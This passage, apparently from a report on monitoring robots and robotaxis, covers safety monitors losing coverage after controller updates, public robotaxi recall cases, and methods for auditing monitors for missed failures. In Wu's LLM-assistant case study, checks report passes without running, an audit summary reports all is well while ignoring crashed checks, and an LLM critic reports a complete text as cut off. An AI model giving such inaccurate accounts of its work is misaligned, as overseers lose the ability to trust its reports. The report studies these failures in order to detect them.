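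At the first stage, the car crashed about once per kilometre without the monitor, and even at the fifth it crashed about once every 2.4 km. Terrosi and colleagues chose an immature controller so that they could count many crashes, and they warn against applying their numbers to real vehicles. They say the result proves that the effect can occur but does not show how common it is.

In this experiment, the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. In real traffic, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. With the fifth controller and twice the vehicles, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.8% of safe time steps, or one every 12.5 seconds. The rate was similar for the second controller, so counting crashes from needless braking might not have changed the comparison much, but it could have made both cars look considerably worse. Terrosi and colleagues add that training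 could also do harm by teaching a controller bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely on its own, but that prompt the monitor to brake at a dangerous moment.

Nobody appears to have published a replication with a more mature controller, but more recent studies address related problems. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) examines what happens when a vehicle changes but its safety shield, a monitor that blocks unsafe actions, does not. Simulated collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle was heavier, because the shield's assumptions about braking were out of date. Correcting those assumptions eliminated collisions in every configuration tested. With weak brakes, however, the corrected shield intervened more often because the vehicle needed more room to stop. The study supports updating a monitor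 when the vehicle changes, but a new mix of hazards may have no such simple correction. For example, updating a braking value would not enable a lidar monitor to predict a pedestrian's next step.

A monitor that is itself a trained model may also be unreliable for driving behaviour that is rare in its training data (*EvoEye*, 2026). *EvoEye* therefore uses the current monitor to choose new simulated scenarios, then retrains the monitor on the results. After a controller update, behaviour that used to be rare may become common.

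### Training the controller on its monitor's alarms

Every intervention by a safety monitor records a situation that the controller handled badly, so developers have a reason to train the controller on these records. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) pairs a learned controller with a more trustworthy safety controller that takes over when it predicts a violation, then turns the safety controller's actions into new training examples. One of its case studies is simulated driving. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) also gets additional training data from its monitors' warnings.

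This kind of training could lower coverage faster than ordinary training. In the example with two types of hazard, the original controller causes 78 successful interventions, of which 72 involve type A. If developers train only on these interventions, 92% of their examples show the type that the monitor already handles well. Type B, the pedestrians that the monitor often misses, hardly appears in the data, although it causes 14 of the 22 crashes. In the extreme case, the new controller avoids every situation that the monitor would have resolved but still creates all the others. The monitor's coverage then falls to zero, and the car crashes as often as before.

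As long as the monitor stayed in place, the training would have made the car brake less often but no safer. It would do harm only if it also made the remaining hazards more frequent, for instance by teaching the controller to steer around stopped vehicles and closer to pedestrians. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on alarms would make the loss of coverage worse but do not test it. Developers can reduce the risk by also training on crashes and near misses that the monitor failed to detect, which they have to find by other means.

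### What to test after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude from their experiment that developers should test the controller and monitor together after each controller update, though they acknowledge that this requires much more work than testing the two separately. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, extends the rule to everything between the sensors and the motors, including the backup controller that takes over after an alarm. An update can change both the situations a robot gets into and the internal features that a monitor reads, which is why failure scores can stop ranking cases correctly after a policy switch. Zhou and colleagues offer these checks as their own synthesis of the literature, not as a tested procedure.

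To test the monitor by type of hazard, developers would run the old and new controllers through the same scenarios, with and without the monitor. For each type, they would count the hazards and the crashes that the monitor failed to prevent. In the example, they would find that type A crashes had fallen from 8 to 1 and type B crashes had risen from 14 to 24.5. From the total alone, they could tell that something had gone wrong, but not where to improve the monitor.

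A new controller may approach the same kind of obstacle faster or from a different angle, so the monitor's coverage within a hazard type can change along with the mix of hazards. Keeping the old coverage for each type and measuring only the new mix would work in the example, where coverage within each type is constant, but could give the wrong answer in practice. A list of types will also omit some hazards, and only a test of the whole system can show how often those lead to a crash.

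A test may produce too few hazards of a rare type to measure the monitor's coverage precisely. If it produces 20 type B hazards and the monitor resolves six, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is about 12% to 54%. Developers can create more of these hazards in simulation to measure coverage, but they have to estimate how often each type occurs from ordinary driving with the new controller.

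Statistical methods can reduce the new testing needed after a change by giving some weight to earlier results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this for new versions of an autonomous vehicle, using partial knowledge of how the failure rates before and after the change are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer conditions, where an assessor may have good reason to believe that the risk has not increased. After a controller update, the assessor needs good reason to believe this about the complete car, including its monitor. In Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, an assessor who saw only the results without the monitor would have been confident that the fifth controller was an improvement on the second, but it did not improve the car with the monitor.

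Scoring a monitor together with the system it watches can also help. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this for a perception system, measuring how much safety the monitor adds and penalising the pair for every error the monitor misses. The score applies to only one combination of versions, so developers have to recalculate it when either part changes.

During operation, the robot should log both the action its controller proposed and the action it carried out. Zhou and colleagues point out that frequent corrections by a monitor can otherwise hide an unsafe policy. They also warn against raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions. Doing this after a controller update would lower the monitor's coverage further, and the log would show fewer interventions whether or not the thresholds had changed.

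## How failures of deployed robotaxis came to light

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and laboratories, where researchers know how every episode ended. The public record of robotaxi failures in service in the United States is unusually detailed, because the cars drive among witnesses and their operators must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Robotaxi controllers are partly learned. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move, according to a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) released the review with an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

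A company that identifies a safety defect files a safety recall with NHTSA. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software, which the company installs itself because it owns the fleet. The recall report includes a chronology, but the company writes it, and the form has no question about who noticed the fault first.

### What operators record and watch

Cruise's cars recorded lidar scans, images from cameras on all sides, and the software's predictions and plans. They also checked their own hardware and software and ranked malfunctions on a five-step scale. A car could finish its shift with a malfunction at the first step, but stopped quickly in its lane for one at the fifth.

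*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that nobody supervised Cruise's cars continuously. After a collision, a car sent a three-second video to contractors in Arizona, who could connect to its cameras and microphones. A 14-second video followed within minutes, but Cruise could copy the full recording only after bringing the car back to one of its buildings.

Waymo's and Zoox's cars also contact remote staff for information or guidance, and Tesla's remote operators can drive the car themselves. As with Nomagic's warehouse robots, the remote staff may never learn of a failure that the software does not recognise.

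The table shows how long each correction took. Unless otherwise noted, the last column gives the number of days from the first known event to the end of the software update.

| Case | First known event | Who noticed first | Correction | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Cruise, pedestrian dragged | 2 Oct 2023 | Probably remote staff | Recall filed 7 Nov 2023 | 36 (to filing) |
| Zoox, lane crossings | 26 Aug 2025 | Not stated for the first event; Zoox found the others | 19 Dec 2025 | 115 |
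| Waymo, school buses | 22 Sep 2025 | Unclear | 17 Nov 2025, but violations continued | 56 |
| Waymo, freeway work zones | 11 Apr 2026 | Not stated | 29 Jun 2026 | 79 |
| Waymo, flooded road | 20 Apr 2026 | Not stated | Driving restrictions the same day; final remedy pending on 6 May | 0 (to restrictions) |
| Zoox, smoke | 20 Jun 2026 | Not stated | 15 Jul 2026 | 25 |

### Lane crossings that Zoox found in its own data

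In August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of that lane. Zoox then monitored its field data for similar events until early December and found 62 unnecessary lane crossings near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). None had caused a crash. The causes included double-parked vehicles that the software had mislabelled, unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. A November update fixed some of the problems, and a December update addressed further causes.

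In this case, Zoox's own monitoring revealed the extent of a fault before anyone was hurt. Zoox does not explain how it learned of the first event or which signals it searched. Telemetry is well suited to detecting lane crossings because a program can compare a car's recorded position with a map, but someone still has to judge whether each crossing was necessary. The affected software had already been on public roads since 13 March, more than five months before the first event in the chronology.

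### Smoke, water and closed lanes

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how it braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it backwards, and first responders put out traffic cones, which the scene had lacked. Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because their software might not detect heavy smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall announcement, the top US vehicle-safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

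The hard braking and the remote guidance would both be easy to find in a log, but they came after the car had entered the scene. Zoox looked for similar events and concluded that this was the only one, but the report does not describe the search. If the search relied on hard braking or requests for remote guidance, it would have missed a car that drove through smoke without either.

On 20 April 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, detected a possibly impassable flood on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, slowed down and drove on. The car's data therefore included the hazard, and a monitor could have flagged any car that kept moving after such a detection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by restricting driving in places and at times with a high flood risk. Four days later, it decided to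 recall 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo's work-zone failures took longer to correct. Six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began its review on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

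According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the May events may have occurred because the software failed to recognise the work zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the first case, the car's internal record may look like an ordinary drive on an open road. A list of planned closures would provide independent evidence of the work zone, but only if the closure had been announced. Waymo's remedy includes changes to how it identifies possible entry into planned work zones.

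Waymo does not disclose who first noticed any of these cars, or why the review began nine days after the first event. In a statement in Quartz (2026), the company said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified regulators itself, but a worker at the site, a passenger or an internal alarm could have prompted that response.

### School buses and the cameras on them

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm extended. In 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated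 that the car was blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

Waymo's chronology begins on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo says it identified this event "through field monitoring". In October, its engineers investigated an increased rate of such events and found the cause. The company's monitoring therefore detected a pattern, and the cars' data must have been enough to recognise at least some violations.

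It is less clear whether Waymo noticed first. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about an incident with a Waymo car in Atlanta, also on 22 September. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stops, then drives around the front of the bus and past children getting off. This may be the event in Waymo's chronology, but Waymo gives no location and does not mention a full stop. Waymo also does not say when its monitoring picked out the event, so the media report could have come first.

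In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses provided the evidence. The Atlanta case prompted the school district to check its recordings, and it found 20 violations by Waymo vehicles since the school year began in August. The district's assistant police chief said bus drivers had reported none of them, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains that the recordings go automatically to a company called BusPatrol, whose staff filter out doubtful cases. District police then decide whether to issue a citation.

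The cameras also made it possible to check whether Waymo's correction had worked. Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of 19 violations had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. Some of the five cars may still have had the old software, but that cannot explain a violation on 1 December, after the rollout, involving a bus that had been flashing its lights for almost a minute (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

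The August release probably does not explain every earlier violation. Waymo deployed it widely only in mid-September, but Austin's count starts in August. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations in a count that starts in May 2025. An operator that searched only for behaviour caused by the new release could miss cars that passed buses for other reasons.

On 12 January 2026, a remote worker's mistake contributed to another violation in Austin. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by NTSB, the federal accident-investigation agency. A monitor that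 treated the worker's answer as correct would have recorded a resolved query and a normal trip. To catch the mistake, it would have had to check the answer against the images.

### How Cruise's car misclassified a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries. Koopman reconstructs the sequence from Exponent's review.

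| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| −0.78 | Pedestrian enters the car's lane; braking now would have avoided contact |
| −0.3 | Software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | Front bumper hits her at about 30 km/h; software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Left front wheel spins against the trapped pedestrian |
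| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | Car comes to rest |

Cruise's software estimated the severity of a collision partly from the type of object and the side of the car it had hit, and used that estimate to choose how to stop. In this case the pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. The tracking data from just before the impact were poor, and the software misidentified which side of the car had been hit. It then started a manoeuvre designed to move a car out of traffic after a less serious collision.

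Exponent also found that the software had lost the pedestrian's location and had the car's own location wrong, according to Carrier Management (2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* notes that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not register this.

Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction that contributed to the collision, and the car was not in a degraded state beforehand, so fault codes would not have given any warning. The car later detected wheel slip, a simple signal from its own motion, and stopped a manoeuvre that might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The software treated the slip as a loss of traction and did not recognise that someone was trapped. A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never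 classified them.

Remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact, were probably the first to see what had happened. In later interviews with Cruise, one described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another described seeing the car already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. But Quinn Emanuel, whose investigators could not interview the two remote workers, found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging that night, apart from photos and videos taken by a contractor at the scene.

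News of the dragging spread slowly inside Cruise. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement saying that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The full video became available at 2:14 a.m. At 3:45, more than six hours after the collision, an engineer who had looked at data from the remote-assistance centre told colleagues about the dragging. Cruise's system did not notify anyone that the video was available until 6:28, after it had processed the rest of the car's data.

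Regulators had more difficulty finding out about the dragging. Cruise's representatives did not mention it in their first meetings on 3 October, relying instead on a video that connection problems disrupted in several meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Two weeks later, Cruise filed a recall for software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary, according to NHTSA.

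### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and this can happen quickly. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a remote worker called 911, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

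Crashes also tend to lead to faster corrections. Zoox reported a crash on 13 April 2025 and had updated all affected cars by 17 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). The lane crossings, which caused no crashes, took almost four months to correct, although they also had several causes.

The order does not cover cases where a car breaks a traffic rule or blocks an ambulance but no crash occurs. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, its summary listed no crashes and one media report. An email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), shows that the regulator relied on the school district's letter for its questions to Waymo about Austin. Zoox had to report the smoke event under a separate programme for vehicles exempt from certain federal rules. Without that requirement, the public might have learned of the event only through the recall or a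 witness.

A crash report can be hard to interpret if parts of it are redacted. Tesla had asked NHTSA to redact parts of its reports as confidential business information. Unredacted entries published in 2026 showed that remote operators had been driving in at least two crashes in Austin, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, an operator drove a robotaxi up a kerb and into a metal fence after the safety monitor, an employee in the car, had asked for help. In January 2026, a robotaxi driven by a remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 14 km/h. Anyone relying on the redacted entries could have blamed Tesla's software for these crashes.

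Other redactions remove the figures needed to calculate a rate. NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars had driven through school zones. The answer appears blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so readers cannot compare the Santa Monica collision with the number of uneventful trips.

### Why public cases cannot give a miss rate

Suppose two robotaxi companies each have 100 faults in a year. One company's monitor finds 90 of them and the other's finds 10. Both companies fix what they find without publicity, and outsiders notice four of the remaining faults at each company. The public record then shows four misses for each, although one monitor found nine times as many faults as the other. Safety recalls reveal some of the faults companies find themselves, but only those the companies classify as safety defects.

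The sample also favours failures that happen in front of people or cameras. If a robotaxi illegally passes a bus in Austin, the incident is likely to appear in the record because cameras on the bus film it. If the same car blocks a cyclist on an empty street, the incident may go unreported. An increase in public cases can therefore reflect more failures, more cameras or more open reporting by the company.

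The Austin recordings could support a narrower estimate, because BusPatrol selects violations without using Waymo's data. If Waymo disclosed how many of the 24 violations its monitoring had flagged before it heard from the district, that share would be an estimate of the monitoring's recall for this type of failure. If it had flagged 18, for example, the estimate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 90%. This estimate would not apply to smoke, work zones or streets without buses.

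NHTSA's rules for motor vehicles do not cover warehouse arms or humanoid robots in factories, and they probably do not cover pavement delivery robots either. It is unclear whether any authority publishes a comparable record for these machines. Workplace-injury reports might include some accidents, but not errors that injure no one, such as a badly packed box. European monitoring duties may eventually add information. Few outsiders see a robot in a closed warehouse, so a lack of public cases does not show that its monitor misses fewer failures than a robotaxi's.

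## Combining monitors and auditing them for misses

Every monitor described so far misses some types of failure, so operators have good reason to run several at once. A second monitor helps more when it catches failures that the first one misses.

Suppose an operator stops the robot when either of two monitors raises an alarm. If they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of all failures, then:

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

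Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. If each monitor misses 30% of failures, the formula simplifies to 9% + 21% × *ρ*. The table applies it to the hypothetical fleet from the beginning, which has 200 failures a day.

| The monitors miss | *ρ* | Missed by both | Missed failures a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never the same failures | −0.43 | 0% | 0 |
| Failures independently | 0 | 9% | 18 |
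| Partly the same failures | 0.5 | 19.5% | 39 |
| Exactly the same failures | 1 | 30% | 60 |

Different monitors' misses are rarely independent, because some failures are harder to detect than others. Suppose two monitors both miss the 20% of failures that leave no trace in the telemetry, and each misses one in eight of the rest. Each misses 30% overall. Even if their errors on the detectable failures are independent, together they still miss 21%. A third monitor of the same kind would lower this only to 20.2%.

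The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate is between 5% and 10%, or up to 980 false alarms a day. An operator who wants to keep the combined rate at 5% can set each monitor's threshold to give a 2.5% rate, but each will then miss more failures. A fair test therefore compares the pair with a single monitor that has the same number of false alarms as the pair.

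Requiring both monitors to agree, as FIPER does, reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%, but the pair misses 51% of failures.

### Choosing monitors that read different evidence

A second score computed from the same policy features cannot recover information that the policy's encoder has discarded. Voting among similar monitors can also add little. In FailBench, the three best video judges all received the same images, and their majority vote was barely better than the best judge alone. Sentinel uses more varied evidence. It combines a detector that monitors the policy's plans with one that monitors video, and together they detected more failures than either did alone.

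A scale under the finished box could be a useful second monitor for the packing robot in Erlangen. It would register the extra weight if the robot packed two bags instead of one, even if the policy was confident when it picked them up. A light barrier across the top of the box would detect a cable that sticks up, which the scale would miss. Neither device needs a learned model or access to the robot's software.

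Monitors can also fail together because they share a computer, a network or a way of notifying people. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes this in a personal-assistant program that uses large language models to run scheduled jobs and send messages to its owner. When the program's message gateway was down for nine hours, three separate safeguards also failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked both alert channels, including the emergency one. A program that checked the gateway logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. A robot operator can reduce this risk by sending alarms about a lost connection over a different connection.

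### Reviewing episodes without alarms

The operator has to examine episodes without alarms to find out how many failures the monitors still miss. The hypothetical fleet has 9,370 of these episodes a day. The operator draws 300 at random, and reviewers check the actual result of each, for example by opening the box. The reviewers also check every alarm and confirm 140 failures.

Suppose that the reviewers find no failures among the 300. If a share *p* of all episodes without an alarm had failed, the chance of this result would be:

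(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on *p*. At that rate, the monitor would have missed 94 failures, so its recall is at least 140 / (140 + 94), or about 60%.

In this example the monitor misses 60 failures a day, so a sample of 300 contains 1.9 of them on average. Reviewers would find none on about one day in seven. If they find two, the best estimate is 62 missed failures and a recall of 69%, close to the true 70%. But the upper bound rises to about 2.1%, or 196 missed failures, so recall could be as low as 42%.

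To support the stronger claim that recall is at least 90%, the operator would need to review about 1,800 episodes without finding a failure, which would take six days at 300 a day. This monitor would not pass, because 1,800 episodes would contain about 12 missed failures.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise only 80%, the upper bound on missed failures rises to 117 and the lower bound on recall falls to 54%. Reviewers who watch the robot's own camera recordings may overlook the same failures as a video judge, so they need to inspect the product itself where possible. They can do this only if someone holds the selected boxes back before they leave the building.

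Reviewers will probably find more failures if they concentrate on episodes that almost triggered an alarm, but they will learn less about how many failures the monitor missed elsewhere. Suppose they check 250 of the 1,000 highest-scoring episodes and 50 of the other 8,370. If none of those 50 has failed, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is still 5.8%, or about 490 missed failures. Confident failures in familiar scenes would mostly be in this group. An operator can review high-scoring episodes to find examples for improving the monitor, but should draw a separate random sample to estimate recall.

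### Injecting known faults

A random sample contains few examples of a rare fault, so operators also need to create faults deliberately. They write down which alarm should go off and how soon. Then they introduce the fault, record what happens, restore normal conditions and repeat the run without the fault to check for false alarms. The table lists some suitable tests for the packing robot, which should run at low speed with nobody nearby during these tests.

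| Fault | How to create it | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | Repeat the last image with new timestamps | Comparison of images with joint movement |
| Old images | Delay each image by 200 ms but keep its capture time | Timestamp check |
| Loose gripper finger | Disconnect one finger from its motor | Check of grip force or finger position |
| Two bags in one grasp | Stick two bags together | Scale or camera check |
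| False success | Leave a cable on top of the product | Success flag and inspection of the box |

A test for missed failures should begin as close to the physical fault as possible. If engineers write a high force value into the log, they test the alarm rule but not the force sensor, its cable or the software that reads it.

In Wu's system, developers have to deliberately cause the problem that each new check is meant to detect, to prove that the check works. One such test revealed that 67 existing checks had done nothing for months. The software looked for their code in the wrong field, found an empty string, ran it and recorded a pass each time.

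If a monitor detects the same fault in all of 30 trials, the 95% lower bound for its recall on that fault is about 90%. This bound applies only to the test conditions, and recalls for different fault types can't be averaged into an overall figure without knowing how common each type is. A monitor that detects nine of ten injected fault types and misses the tenth would have a recall of 50% if the tenth caused half of the failures in service.

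Fault injection also tests only faults someone has thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them, though they could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the cause belonged to a category that no check had ever covered. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. On this evidence, fault injection works well for confirming that an old problem has not returned but poorly for finding new ones.

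Standard test suites could widen the range of faults tested. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a suite that disturbs a robot system while it runs, for example by degrading its sensors or replacing a software component. The suggested measures include how long the system takes to detect worsening conditions and how many times it wrongly continues. An operator could run such tests alongside the joint tests of controller and monitor that each update requires.

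### Comparing failures found in two ways

Customers also report failures, and the overlap between their reports and the monitor's alarms helps estimate how many failures both missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals are in a population. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose that the fleet's telemetry reveals 140 failures, customers report 50, and 40 appear in both lists. Telemetry has found 40 of the 50 failures that customers know about, or 80%. If those 50 are typical of all failures, the 140 are also 80% of the total:

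estimated total = 140 × 50 / 40 = 175

The two lists contain 150 different failures, so this estimate implies that 25 remain undiscovered. The true total is 200, so 50 actually remain. The estimate is too low because telemetry and customers both detect obvious failures more easily than subtle ones. The next table shows how this could happen.

| Type of failure | True total | Found by telemetry | Found by customers | Found by both | Estimated total |
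|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious | 120 | 108 | 40 | 36 | 120 |
| Subtle | 80 | 32 | 10 | 4 | 80 |
| All, without separating types | 200 | 140 | 50 | 40 | 175 |

Within each type, the two ways of finding failures are independent, so the formula gives the right answer. When the operator combines the types, the formula gives 175, which is 12.5% too low. Collecting ten times as many reports would make the estimate look more precise but would not reduce this error. Estimating each type separately solves the problem in this example, but in practice an operator may not know which characteristics make a failure hard to find. Failures that neither telemetry nor customers can detect would not appear in any row.

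Matching errors also change the estimate. A customer who reports a missing cable may not know which robot packed the box. If the operator failed to match 5 of the 40 shared failures, the overlap would fall to 35 and the estimate would be 200, which would be correct only because two errors happened to cancel.

The method fails if workers repair every box that triggers an alarm before shipping it. Customers would then report only the 10 failures that telemetry had missed, so the overlap, which the formula divides by, would be zero. The operator therefore needs a second check done on the boxes before anyone acts on the alarms, such as the scale at the end of the line. The school-bus cameras in Austin had this advantage, since they recorded violations whether or not Waymo's monitoring had detected them.

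### Checking that the monitor itself is running

A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so its failure can look like an improvement in the robot if nobody checks that the monitor is running. In Wu's system, a monitoring script crashed on malformed text and stayed down for seven days because no other program was watching it. In the hypothetical fleet, a monitor that was down for seven days would miss 980 failures that it would normally catch.

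Operators can test the whole system by sending a recording of a known failure through it once per shift and confirming that the alarm reaches the person who is supposed to respond. This is a better test than a heartbeat from the monitoring program, which is not enough on its own, and it also covers the network and the notification settings, which blocked the alarms during the nine-hour outage.

The operator should also compare the number of episodes the monitor has scored with the number the robots have run. If a monitor with 70% recall crashes on a random 10% of episodes, and the dashboard counts these as episodes without an alarm, its recall falls to 63%. It falls further if the crashes tend to happen when a sensor fails. Putting these episodes in a third category, "not checked", makes the gap visible. Wu's system made this mistake in its own audit. A summary counted the checks that found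 a problem but ignored those that crashed, so it reported that everything was in order.

The same confusion can mislead people who are already investigating a fault. Wu's backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. During the search for the cause, the operating system denied several diagnostic tools access to data. The tools returned empty results, which were recorded as normal. Wu's tools now report denied access separately from empty results.

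False alarms have one benefit, which is that they show the monitor is working. If the hypothetical fleet has 100 robots, each causes 6.3 alarms a day on average. If alarms occur independently, the chance that a given robot causes none in a day is about 0.2%, so an operator who investigated every robot without alarms would make an unnecessary check only about once every five or six days. This test becomes weaker as the monitor improves and false alarms become rarer, because a day without alarms is normal for a robot that averages one every ten days.

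Audits need to leave the system unchanged. Wu once let an audit program correct the settings it was checking, and a bug in the program created duplicate scheduled jobs three times, so the rule is now that audits only observe.

### How people found failures that automatic checks missed

Wu's study is also a useful analogy for an operator relying on automatic checks alone. It covers 22 incidents over eight weeks in a system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks. In each incident, something was wrong for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic indicator showed that the system was healthy.

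People found about 70% of these hidden failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow summary or a missing report. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week looking at the output as an ordinary user would. For a packing robot, the equivalent would be opening some finished boxes.

The 70% does not mean that people find most failures in general. Wu included only incidents that the automatic checks had initially missed, so those checks were bound to do badly. The system's one operator was unusually attentive, and the study omits failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended. Wu and an AI model, Claude, both developed the system and classified the incidents, with no independent reviewer. The system's owner also reads the text it produces every day, whereas a robot may produce thousands of boxes that nobody opens until they reach a customer.

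Wu has tried to automate part of the human check with a language model that criticises the previous day's output. The model found real problems, but it also looked for files in the wrong place and reported that a complete text was cut off. A video judge used to audit a robot's monitor would need the same tests as the monitor.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

Operators can carry out these audits voluntarily, but standards and laws increasingly require some kind of monitoring after deployment. UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard also requires safety performance indicators, which test this argument against data from the product's life. Each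 indicator has a measured value and a threshold, and is tied to a specific claim in the safety case.

For example, an operator might claim that at most 1% of episodes without an alarm are failures. The operator would check a random sample of these episodes and compare the 95% upper bound on the failure rate with the 1% threshold. A sample of 300 with no failures would meet the threshold. With two failures, the bound would be 2.1%, so the operator could no longer rely on the claim and would have to investigate or collect more data.

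The number of alarms a day would be a poor indicator for this claim, because a monitor that had stopped working would raise none and get the best possible score. Recall on injected faults would be better, but it would support only a claim about those faults. The standard's definition lets the operator choose the value and threshold, so its usefulness depends on whether those choices would reveal misses.

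UL lists mining, agricultural and maintenance vehicles and light drones among the products the standard covers, and expects later standards to adapt it to specialised uses. According to the scope text published by GlobalSpec, the standard assumes that the product operates without human intervention, and does not cover how much human supervision of the control task reduces or increases risk. Many deployed robots depend on human supervisors, such as the remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Operators of these robots would need a separate procedure for auditing the people who respond to alarms.

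### Post-market monitoring in the EU

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data after sale, throughout each system's lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from the companies that use the system or from "other sources", which could include inspections and customer complaints as well as telemetry. The article sets no minimum recall or sample size, so a provider could collect a lot of telemetry without estimating how many failures the telemetry misses.

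*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements that this monitoring is meant to check. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas of use listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. Except for systems intended for public authorities, those already on the market before these dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly.

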